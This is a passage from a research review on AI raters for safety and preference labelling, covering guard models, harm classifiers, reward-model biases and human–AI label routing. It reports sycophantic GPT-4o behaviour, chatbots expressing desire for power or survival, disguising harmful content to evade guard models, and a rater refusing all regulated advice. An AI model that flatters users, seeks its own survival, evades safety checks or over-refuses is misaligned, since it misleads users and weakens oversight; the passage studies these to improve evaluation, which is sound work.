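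They also found Gemini better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. Some answers predicted a person's credit score in a single sentence, with no warning that it was a guess. In one case, Gemini called the English original safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, although neither had one. AI raters in the earlier comparison with local readers had similar trouble detecting missing cultural context. Much of the danger in bad financial or medical advice also comes from what it leaves out, such as a question about the user's circumstances.

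The study had no human reference labels, so it measured consistency rather than accuracy. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict on all six language versions of every advice and decision answer, but a rater that calls everything safe would do the same. Inconsistent verdicts prove an error only if the versions mean the same thing, and not all the translations were checked. In a further test, GPT-4o mini rewrote each advice answer in ten ways. Some rewrites were more cautious and others more assertive, so a rater may have good reason to consider the cautious ones safer.

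These results show that the choice of AI rater affects labels for advice and automated decisions much more than labels for violence, but they don't show how often AI raters mislabel financial advice. All six models were mid-sized or economical, and stronger models might agree more.

### Guard models and categories held out of training

A more direct test of unfamiliar harms is to remove a category from a guard model's training examples and check whether the model still recognises it. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) did this with four of the 14 risk categories in WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts labelled safe or unsafe. On three of them, the guard model did about as well as it had with no category removed. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2 per cent.

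The paper calls that figure reasonable for a topic the model had never seen, but the model still missed nearly four in ten of the unsafe prompts. Performance probably fell more on copyright because a request to reproduce a song looks like any other request for text, and the harm depends on who owns the words. Prompts about violence, fraud and hatred have more in common, so a model can apply what it learned from some of these topics to the others. Unqualified financial advice is closer to copyright, since the same sentence can be acceptable from a licensed adviser but not from a chatbot. The test used only unsafe prompts on the held-out topics, so a model that flagged every prompt would have passed.

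Other results suggest that guard models learn some harms much better than others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several guard models across many subject areas and found that their performance varied widely between risk categories, which it attributes partly to developers under-representing some risks. When the researchers disguised harmful content to get it past the models, they succeeded less often with severe harms than with milder ones. WildGuard let through almost none of the content in categories that the EU's AI Act prohibits, but more in less serious categories.

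### Internal-state classifiers and the same models asked directly

A general-purpose model may contain much more information about harm than a detector built from a limited set of examples. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed this by testing the same models in two ways.

A language model represents a request internally as long lists of numbers as it reads. Developers can train a simple classifier to sort these lists into harmful and harmless requests, which takes little computation because the model doesn't have to write anything. Wang and colleagues trained such classifiers on seven models, using harmful requests from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another. The classifiers were more than 98 per cent accurate on new items from the same datasets, but they recognised between 0 and 30.5 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a different collection.

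The researchers then tested what the classifiers had learned. They replaced the harmful words in requests with harmless ones but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers labelled 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless copies as harmful, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers reworded the copies to no longer resemble the original requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The classifiers also reacted to individual words, flagging 40 to 80 per cent of innocent requests such as how to "kill" a computer process. A basic filter that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the classifiers on familiar data.

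The models did much better than the classifiers when asked directly whether each request was safe or unsafe. With no training for the task, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B labelled 96.5 to 99.5 per cent of the HarmBench requests unsafe and at least 99.8 per cent of the ordinary requests safe. The classifiers therefore failed because their training examples had taught them a shortcut, not because the models lacked knowledge.

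This test used new datasets but no new harm category. HarmBench consists mostly of requests for help with serious and obvious misconduct. It came out before any of these models did, so their training text may have included some of its requests. The models' high scores when asked directly are therefore weak evidence of how well they would judge a subtle or recent harm.

The classifiers failed on a new dataset, while the guard model in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* handled three of four new topics. One likely reason is that the guard model's held-out topics came from the same dataset as its training examples, so the prompts had the same style. The two methods also differ in other ways that could affect the comparison, but it suggests that a change in how people phrase harmful requests can weaken a trained detector more than a change in subject. A developer who tests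 only new subjects would miss this weakness.

### Raters that read the policy when they judge

If a model has already learned much about harm, a developer can define a new category in the prompt instead of training the model on it. General-purpose models can take any policy as input, and some guard models now can too. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, found that only four of the guard models it compared could sort prompts into user-defined harm categories.

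*LPG* (2026) tested how much such raters depend on the policy text. It used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, with and without written reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply policies that users write. With the whole policy, their F1 scores were 27, 55 and 57 per cent. Without any policy, all three fell below 6 per cent because the models labelled nearly everything safe. Accuracy fell by only 12 to 20 percentage points, so accuracy alone would greatly understate the failure.

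The researchers also removed from the policy only the rule that a text had broken, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen changed its verdict to safe in 64 per cent of cases, or 82 per cent with written reasoning, while DynaGuard did so in 36 per cent.

*LPG* treats DynaGuard's result as a fault, since a rater that ignores the policy can't serve a developer who has chosen to allow something. But the same behavior is useful when the policy's author forgot a harm, because the rater can still flag it. A rater that follows the written rules more closely is therefore more likely to miss harms they leave out.

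A rater may fail to apply a rule even when it is in the prompt. *SafePyramid* (2026) gave models policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest contained independent rules, the next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest used unfamiliar frameworks for deciding what was allowed. Almost every model did worse at each successive level. GPT-5.5 did best overall, averaging only 54.2 per cent on the benchmark's main measure.

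Smaller guard models did much better when given one rule at a time. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight OpenAI model that reads policies, scored 23.6 per cent with the full policy and 52.4 per cent with separate rules. For such models, much of the difficulty is working out which rules apply and how they combine. A developer who adds a new harm to a long policy may therefore get worse labels than one who asks about that harm separately, although asking about each rule separately requires many more model calls.

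AI raters can also fail to follow explicit instructions. Some replies to harmful requests begin with "Sure, here is how" but contain nothing usable. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *HarmMetric Eval* that AI raters tended to overestimate the harm in these replies, even when their prompts told them to treat such text as harmless. As with the internal-state classifiers, wording seems to have mattered more than content. For the same reason, a rater could underestimate the harm in a harmful reply written in a helpful tone.

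### Judging a newly described harm

The chatbot's remark that it understands the retired man better than his daughter does would break a rule in *EUDAIMONIA*. The benchmark tests whether chatbots flatter users, claim human feelings, present themselves as a replacement for human relationships or try to prolong conversations. Few of these behaviours appear in traditional safety policies, so the researchers had to write the rules first. They held listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists, consulted trust-and-safety staff at AI companies and worked with lawyers involved in court cases about young users who had died by suicide or been drawn into sexual relationships with chatbots.

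The AI rater, Claude Opus 4.6, then assessed one response at a time, answering a separate question for each rule. Its ratings agreed closely with people's in the first check, on 90 responses (a kappa of 0.71, as reported earlier), even though most guard models have no category for this kind of harm.

A second check tested each of nine rules separately on 20 responses per rule. The AI rater's overall agreement with human annotators was somewhat lower, at a kappa of 0.65, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.73. The AI rater did best at judging whether a chatbot had invented personal details, such as a childhood or a home, and agreed with the annotators 97.5 per cent of the time. On flattery it agreed with them only 70 per cent of the time, though they agreed with one another 90 per cent of the time. Agreement was also 70 per cent on whether a chatbot had deferred to a user's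 mistaken claim, compared with 80 per cent between annotators.

Twenty responses per rule is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible. A rater can spot an invented childhood from the text alone, but to recognise flattery it has to judge how much praise the user's message deserved.

Some of the agreement comes from fitting the rules to this rater, because the researchers revised the wording until Claude Opus 4.6 gave the verdicts they intended. In the second check, GPT-5.4 used the same rules but reached a kappa of only 0.44 with people, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.59. GPT-5.4 was also much stricter about attempts to prolong a conversation. Across the benchmark, it flagged 79.3 per cent of the relevant responses, compared with 49.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A rule that works with one rater may therefore need new wording, or at least a new human check, when the developer changes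 models.

The annotators belonged to the research group, so they may have understood the rules better than outside raters would. The harms were new to safety policies, but the AI rater had probably read about them, since researchers and journalists had written about flattering chatbots and emotional dependence before Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in 2026. The results show that a rater can apply a new rule to such behaviour, but not how it would handle a harm that no text had described.

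A written rule doesn't help an AI rater detect harm that isn't in the text it judges. In another experiment, the researchers continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user. When the chatbot's first response had followed a rule, it broke that rule in one of its next three responses 45.9 per cent of the time. A preference label for the first response would not have reflected these later violations. Dependence on a chatbot also develops over weeks, and the benchmark measures only behaviour that may lead to it.

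### Sycophancy and emotional reliance at OpenAI

OpenAI ran into this kind of harm after it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the assistant noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

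OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to go ahead.

Researchers had published studies of sycophancy years earlier, and OpenAI's own guidelines included a rule against it. But the company had treated it mainly as a matter of style, so it was missing from the harms tested for before release. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

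Similarly, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025 that it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, along with mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide or self-harm. Its earlier baseline tests in this area had covered suicide and self-harm. A legal complaint filed that August, which *EUDAIMONIA* cites as one of its motivations, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of a teenager who had first used it for homework and later began confiding in it.

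### Whether human feedback did better

Human feedback was part of the problem in the GPT-4o episode. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This could happen without an AI rater overlooking anything, because people favoured replies that pleased them at the time, including flattering ones.

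Yet the first to sense a problem before the release were also human. Unlike the users, these expert testers had experience with earlier versions and could describe a vague concern in words. A thumbs-up or a choice between two answers doesn't let any rater say "this feels off". The local readers who found cultural faults in AI-written stories could also mark anything that seemed wrong and explain why.

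People's advantage with unfamiliar harms therefore seems to come more from their open comments than from their preference labels. Even these comments don't always help, since OpenAI heard the testers' concern but gave more weight to the favourable numbers. An AI rater could also write open comments, but in the study of cultural faults, models asked to mark errors often marked different ones from local readers, so their comments would supplement people's rather than replace them.

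### General and specific principles

Nobody can list every harm in advance, so a developer might give the rater a broad principle and rely on it to work out the details. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They were concerned about behaviours such as a chatbot expressing a desire for power or for its own survival. Ordinary human feedback reduced openly harmful replies but didn't reliably prevent these subtler behaviours.

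AI feedback worked well when its principles named the behaviours. With the largest models, replacing those principles with a single one, roughly to do what is best for humanity, was enough to train assistants that were generally harmless and expressed no interest in power, although the principle didn't mention power. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

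The experiment supports using general principles as a partial safeguard against omissions, but the researchers chose the behaviours to test because they already knew about them. For decades, writers had been describing machines that want power, so the models had plenty of text from which to infer that this was bad for humanity. They would have had much less text about a harm that chatbots had created.

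A general principle covers every harm category in theory, but the later studies show that each model applies its own rule to unfamiliar ones. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six raters simply whether an answer was safe, the raters agreed on violence, but their agreement on advice and automated decisions was no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected all advice in regulated fields. In *EUDAIMONIA*, separate, specific questions produced much closer agreement with people, but only about behaviour that someone had already described.

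A developer can combine specific rules for known harms with a general question for harms the rules miss. The general question will produce less reliable labels, and more false alarms if the rater is cautious. In the retired man's conversation, a rule against unqualified financial advice would catch the advice about the property fund, and a rule against replacing human relationships would catch the last sentence. Without these rules, asking whether the reply served the man's long-term interests might still reveal both faults, though raters would probably disagree more often.

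## What labelling errors do to the trained model

Scattered labelling errors can partly cancel out in training, but the model can learn concentrated errors as a rule. A rater that makes fewer errors can therefore damage the model more if its errors are concentrated.

### Random errors in the Bradley-Terry model

Reward-model training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

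P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent.

Suppose people prefer A with probability p, and an AI rater copies their choices but flips a share e of them at random. A label then favours A in two cases. Either a person prefers A and the rater doesn't flip the choice, which has probability p(1 − e), or a person prefers B and the rater does flip it, which has probability (1 − p)e. Adding these gives the new probability:

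p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). If e is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of one half as p, so the response that people prefer still gets the higher score. If people prefer A 90 per cent of the time and the rater flips a fifth of the labels, 74 per cent of the labels favour A, and A's lead in score shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.

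Random errors slow learning. If a rater flips a fraction e of the labels at random, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to tell which of two closely matched responses is preferred. That is 2.8 times as many when the rater flips a fifth of the labels, and 25 times as many when it flips two-fifths.

### A noisy rater and a rater with a blind spot

Two hypothetical AI raters label 100,000 pairs of responses in which people always agree on the better one. The noisy rater matches people on 80 per cent of the pairs, and its errors are random. The other rater matches people on 92 per cent, but its errors are all of one kind. In the other 8 per cent, one response gives reckless financial advice and the other suggests seeing an adviser, and this rater always chooses the reckless one.

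On the 8,000 financial pairs, the noisy rater produces about 6,400 correct labels and 1,600 wrong ones. Its error rate is the same on every other subject, so its reward model learns to score the better response about 1.4 points higher on every subject. The rater with the blind spot labels all 8,000 financial pairs wrongly, so its reward model ranks those pairs the wrong way round, though it ranks the other 92 per cent correctly.

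Collecting more labels helps only with the noisy rater. If it labelled five similar pairs, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that most of its labels were wrong. With 25 pairs, the chance would be less than 1 in 2,000. If the other rater labelled a million pairs, it would get all 80,000 financial ones wrong.

The reversal happens because more than half of the labels for one recognisable kind of item are wrong. An AI rater that doesn't notice a fault may not get that many wrong. If the qualities it judges by are unrelated to the fault, its labels will be close to random and the reward model will learn no preference. But if the faulty responses tend to be warmer, as in the chatbot's reply to the retired man, the rater can consistently favour them.

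*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's preference probability and the human preference probability for the same prompt and responses. By that definition both raters are biased, although only the blind spot changes which response is preferred more often. The noisy rater is biased because it prefers the better response only 80 per cent of the time, while people always prefer it.

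This comparison assumes plentiful data, clear human preferences and little carry-over between kinds of item. With few labels, the noisy rater could mislabel most items of a rare kind by chance. Carry-over could make the blind spot more or less harmful, because a single network scores every response. The reward model might learn from medical pairs that referring someone to a professional is good, and apply this to finance. It might also learn from financial pairs to favour overconfident advice, and apply that to medicine.

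When people have no clear preference, even a slight consistent bias can decide the ranking. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues this for human raters whose judgements shift with their state at the time. In its example, a shift moves a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53, equivalent to a lead of about 0.12 points. If the shift recurs across a class of prompts, the favoured kind of response gains a steady advantage, and a larger dataset doesn't reliably remove it.

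Reinforcement learning can then magnify that advantage. In theory, it multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, a reward lead of 0.12 turns two equally likely responses into a split of about 77 to 23. Real training only approximates this result, but a bias that is barely visible in the labels could still become obvious in the assistant's answers.

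### Experiments with flipped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested random errors by flipping 10 to 50 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reward models were small, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The smaller model's average score difference between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were flipped, and the larger model's halved at about 33 per cent. For closely matched pairs, the formula above gives a figure of 25 per cent.

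Random label errors affected the order of the responses less than the size of the differences between them, as the formula also predicts. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. However, the reward model relied more on length as the labels became less informative. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent flipped.

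Wu then flipped 30 per cent of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest difference in score or those with the smallest. Flipping the pairs with the largest difference left the reward signal largely intact, and the smaller model reversed its ranking of 23 per cent of test pairs. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model reversed its ranking of 40 per cent.

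This doesn't quite match the example of the two raters, which suggests that rankings on clear pairs would be reversed too. Correct labels on other pairs may have prevented that. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns. If so, position bias could be especially damaging, since it is strongest when two responses are similar in quality. The experiment grouped pairs by how close they were, not by subject, so it can't show whether errors about one country or one harm would affect rankings on other subjects.

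A damaged reward model can also look as if it is working to a developer who watches only its own scores. For each of 200 prompts, Wu had a language model write up to 64 responses and used the reward models to choose the best. A reward model trained with half its labels flipped chose no better than chance, as measured by the one trained on the original labels. But the damaged model's own scores for the chosen responses kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

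Some consistent errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on ratings with different kinds of error. A uniform shift in the ratings hardly affected the model's accuracy, much as a rater that is equally strict with every response can still rank them correctly. Randomising labels did more damage, but accuracy was still 80 per cent with a quarter of the labels random and 72 per cent with three-quarters random, and it fell to about chance only when all of them were random. A systematic error can therefore do less harm than a random one, but it becomes dangerous when it consistently favours the wrong response.

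### Different labels, similar behaviour

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple compared human and synthetic labels for training a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. The synthetic labels came from a hand-written scoring formula, not a language model. Each human label was the majority choice of 50 people who compared the same pair of movements.

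After the first round, the human and synthetic labels matched on 71 per cent of pairs for standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running. The researchers then trained figures on each set of labels and measured their performance relative to a figure trained directly on the formula. For running, where the labels agreed least, performance was nearly the same, at 1.01 with human labels and 0.96 with synthetic ones. The gap was larger for walking (0.87 against 0.69), where the labels agreed most. Low agreement between the labels therefore didn't always lead to a large difference in trained behaviour.

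Human and synthetic labels led to similar performance early in the ten rounds of labelling, but synthetic labels led to better performance by the end. Once the figure was moving fairly well, people seemed less able to guide it further. The test also favoured the synthetic labels, because the same formula produced them and scored the results.

Training only on the pairs with the most human agreement, rather than on a random selection, lowered performance on standing from 0.66 to 0.55 and on walking from 0.87 to 0.56, and changed little on running. Disputed pairs can evidently contain useful information, at least for this task. But choosing the better of two ways to walk is very different from judging a text, so the experiment gives little indication of how AI raters' cultural errors would affect an assistant.

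### Whether AI labels deserve the credit

A model can improve after training on AI labels even if the labels contribute little. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) examined a procedure common at the time, in which developers first trained a model to imitate answers from a teacher, often GPT-3.5, and then trained it on preference labels from a stronger model, GPT-4. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

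When the model had been trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, AI feedback often improved its win rate against an older model by more than 10 percentage points. But training it to imitate GPT-4's answers, without AI feedback, worked as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from making up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers.

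GPT-4 both supplied the preference labels and judged the results. This favoured AI feedback, which makes its small benefit more striking. The test also could not reveal errors in GPT-4's own standards, because GPT-4 would still rate highly a model that had learned them. Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their conclusion to human feedback, since people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. The models they used are also several generations old.

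Their explanation applies to more than GPT-4. In a simulation with error-free preference labels, a weak model trained on its own responses still did worse than one trained to imitate a strong teacher, because too few of its responses were good. Similarly, if neither response in a pair handles a local custom well, the model can't learn to do so from that pair, even if the label is correct.

### When the preferred answers share a style

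A model can also learn an unintended rule from preference labels, even if most of them are correct. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference pairs made in different ways. In one method, each model wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. In another, they always labelled GPT-4o's answer as better than the model's own.

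The choice of method made almost no difference to standard tests of knowledge and reasoning when the researchers used general prompts, but it made a large difference when they used 10,000 safety-related prompts. They gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and counted how many of the model's responses GPT-4o rated with the worst possible harm score. The table shows the results for the newest model from each of the three families.

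| Model | Own responses, ranked by a reward model | Dataset's original human-labelled pairs | GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3% | 25% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 41% | 66% |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned to recognise GPT-4o's style rather than what made an answer safe. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the models' own almost perfectly, and the training error dropped to nearly zero within a few steps. The cause remains uncertain. In a related set-up with human-chosen answers instead of GPT-4o's, controlling for length, formatting or relevance didn't solve the problem.

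In *More is Less*, automatically ranked responses produced safer models than human-labelled pairs did. Lee and colleagues likewise found that AI labels trained a more harmless model than human labels did. But the two sets in *More is Less* also contained different responses, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI labels were better. The paper also didn't vary the number or kind of labelling errors. Its results support the narrower conclusion that a model can learn from a feature the preferred responses share, even if that feature isn't why they were preferred. A model could pick up a cultural bias this way too, if the preferred responses in most pairs reflected one country's manners.

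### Values that reward models bring with them

Reward models show consistent preferences about values. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) varied the values and style of responses separately and found that reward models favoured secular, self-expression values when they had no information about the user. They preferred responses that gave less importance to religion, obedience and national pride and took more liberal positions on abortion and homosexuality. These values are opposite, on both scales of the World Values Survey map, to those of the traditional, survival-oriented group whose members most often raised safety objections that nobody else shared.

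Some of a reward model's bias comes from the language model it is built on rather than from the preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

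Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but then stopped closing. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more were needed to largely remove it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs.

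More labels can therefore weaken a bias that the reward model inherited if those labels go against it, but they can't correct a bias in the labels themselves. The tests used one-word answers and small models, so they don't show how strongly an inherited preference would affect a long reply. They do show that a reward model can be biased even when its labels aren't.

### Whether cultural errors survive training

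The closest evidence about culture comes from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested reward models on 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, with four responses to each. The best model chose the culturally appropriate response 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

The researchers then used 17 reward models to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Reward models that did better on the cultural test produced assistants that did better on three other cultural tests. Accuracy on the first test accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the assistants' scores, compared with less than 10 per cent for accuracy on a general multilingual test, so a developer couldn't have predicted the cultural results from the general test.

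This is good evidence that a reward model's cultural weaknesses matter after training, but it doesn't show that labelling errors caused them. The 17 reward models differed in their training data, underlying language models and settings, any of which could have affected the results. GPT-4o also graded two of the three final tests, so it may have missed some of the same faults. The researchers made the wrong responses by giving language models information about the wrong culture, which probably produced more obvious mismatches than the thick errors that local readers noticed in *JuICE*.

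In a further test, Zhang and colleagues changed either an important cultural detail in a response or something superficial, such as its wording or the name of the culture. The scores of the weaker reward models changed more after the superficial edits. An assistant trained with such a reward model could learn a general habit of naming a country without learning how people there behave.

None of these experiments traced a known cultural labelling error through training to an assistant's behaviour, and no other experiment is known to have done so. The claim that such errors affect behaviour is therefore an inference. It is most plausible for cases like the roughly 10 per cent of items that only one cultural group considers unsafe, because an AI rater that follows the majority would label nearly all of them safe. Even for these items, the evidence comes from ratings of single responses, and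 the reward model might learn the missing standard from other items.

To test this directly, researchers could have local readers and an AI rater label the same pairs of responses, train one copy of a model on each set of labels, and ask other local readers to judge what the copies write. They could train a third copy on the local readers' labels after adding random errors, as many as the AI rater made. Comparing it with the copy trained on the AI rater's labels would show whether the pattern of errors mattered more than their number.

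## Dividing the labelling between AI and human raters

Developers can usually afford human labels for only part of their data, so they have to choose which items people label. Most methods pick the items whose AI labels look doubtful. This works for scattered mistakes, but an AI rater with a blind spot tends to make the same mistake every time, and its labels may not look doubtful.

### Sending doubtful labels to people

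A system can learn which items to decide itself and which to pass to an expert. Researchers call this learning to defer, and *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) reviews work on it in a study of e-commerce data. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, applied a similar idea to preference labels. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels.
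2. The reward model scores the same pairs. The researchers rank the pairs by r(chosen) − r(rejected), the score of the response GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern. A difference near or below zero means that the reward model finds little support for the label or contradicts it.
3. People label pairs from the lower end of the ranking. At the very bottom, where the contradiction is strongest, the method reverses GPT-4o's labels without asking anyone.
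4. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that the old model supported. They leave out many of the doubtful pairs in between, then return to step 2.

The researchers tried this on Anthropic's dialogues (161,000 pairs) and OpenAI's Reddit summaries (93,000 pairs). They used human labels for about 9,700 of the dialogue pairs (6 per cent) and 6,500 of the summary pairs (7 per cent). Accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent for the dialogues and from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent for the summaries. For the dialogues, each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair, and for the summaries 5.3 times as much.

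The choice of pairs explains only part of the improvement. Five rounds of targeted human labelling raised accuracy on the dialogues to 87.7 per cent when the researchers also repeated the human labels and left out doubtful AI labels, but only from 75.0 to 75.8 per cent when they did neither. The comparison with random selection appears to have used neither step, so it probably overstates the benefit of choosing pairs well.

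Xu and colleagues also trained small language models on the different sets of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each trained model's responses to those of the same model before preference training.

| Source of labels | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
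| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The lead over human labels alone is small, since each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

Xu and colleagues used a reward model to alter the "human" labels in this experiment. They trained it on the datasets' existing human labels, then reversed the ones it contradicted, which were 25 per cent of the dialogue labels and 20 per cent of the summary labels. They treated the results as the correct answers throughout. They wanted to remove careless mistakes, and a model trained on the altered dialogue labels did beat one trained on the originals (55.7 against 51.0 per cent). But the procedure also reverses the labels of people whose choices the reward model can't predict from everyone else's. If a small cultural group objected to something that other raters accepted, many of its labels would probably be reversed. The experiment is therefore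 good evidence about recovering widely shared preferences, but weak evidence about recovering those of a minority.

### Blind spots that look like easy items

This kind of routing would not catch the errors of the rater in the earlier example, which always favoured reckless financial advice. A reward model trained on that rater's labels learns to favour reckless advice too, so its scores agree with the labels. The method therefore ranks the financial pairs near the top, among the labels it treats as reliable.

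Xu and colleagues do have people check some labels from the top, but they check less than 0.1 per cent of the data, which is at most 161 pairs for the dialogues, and look only for low overall agreement. If 8 per cent of the labels in the sample were wrong, as in the example, people would still agree with 92 per cent of them, and the check would not flag a problem. Someone who read the 13 or so disagreements might notice that they all concerned money.

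The automatic reversals could turn correct labels into wrong ones. Suppose an AI rater usually prefers the warmer of two answers but, in a few pairs, correctly rejects a warm answer that recommends wine to a host who doesn't drink. Those labels contradict the general pattern, so the method might reverse them.

A second model can also look for errors. *ACT as Human* (2025) uses a critic model to estimate the probability that each machine label is wrong, then samples items for human review according to those probabilities until the budget runs out. This can catch mistakes that the first model made with confidence, if the critic can recognise them. But if neither model has learned about a custom, the critic gives the wrong label a low probability of error, and a person is unlikely to review it.

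Such a system doesn't necessarily improve with experience. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns when to consult experts who can handle only a limited number of cases at a time. When the system accepts an AI answer, it gets no feedback on whether the answer was right, so it learns about the AI's errors only from the cases it sends to experts. If it never sends them financial advice, it can't learn that the AI gets financial advice wrong. To avoid this, a developer can have people label a random sample of the items that the system would leave to the AI. Most of the AI's labels for those items will be correct, so the check will look wasteful, but random sampling doesn't rely on a model to identify doubtful items.

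### Using human labels to guide AI raters

People can also label a small set of items to guide AI raters on the rest. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this approach to clean up a collection of 40 million preference pairs. They repeatedly tested a reward model on human-labelled pairs, picked out those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence, and searched for up to eight similar pairs for each. AI raters then labelled these new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

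The researchers compared several ways of filtering new pairs, judging each by a reward model's average score on standard tests. Filtering by AI raters alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. When the AI raters were given similar human-labelled examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than with AI raters alone. The comparison covered only one of the project's eight rounds, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

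This approach extends each human label to many similar pairs, but it relies on the human-labelled set to reveal the reward model's weaknesses. If the set contains nothing about Indonesian funerals, it can't reveal the reward model's errors on that topic, and the search won't look for similar pairs. In the second stage, which involved no people, the researchers kept existing labels without further review if the reward model agreed with them. An error shared by the original label and the reward model would therefore go uncorrected.

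Adding cheap AI labels can also reduce the benefit of carefully choosing which comparisons to label. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) tested a method for choosing comparisons on Chatbot Arena data, using 15 combinations of human and AI labelling budgets. The method did better on average than a competing method in all 15 cases, and clearly better in 12. But for any given human budget, its relative advantage shrank as the AI budget grew.

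### Agreement among several AI raters

A simpler way to find doubtful labels is to check whether several AI raters agree. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, did this to collect training data for a model that scores grammar corrections. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 each chose the better of two corrections of a sentence. They agreed on 4,846 of 8,093 pairs (59.9 per cent), and the researchers discarded the rest.

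To check the filter, four people judged 50 of the pairs on which the AI raters had been unanimous and 50 of those on which they had split. At least three of the four people chose the same correction for 31 of the unanimous pairs and 19 of the split ones. The AI label matched this human consensus on 24 of the 31 unanimous pairs (77.4 per cent) and 11 of the 19 split pairs (57.9 per cent).

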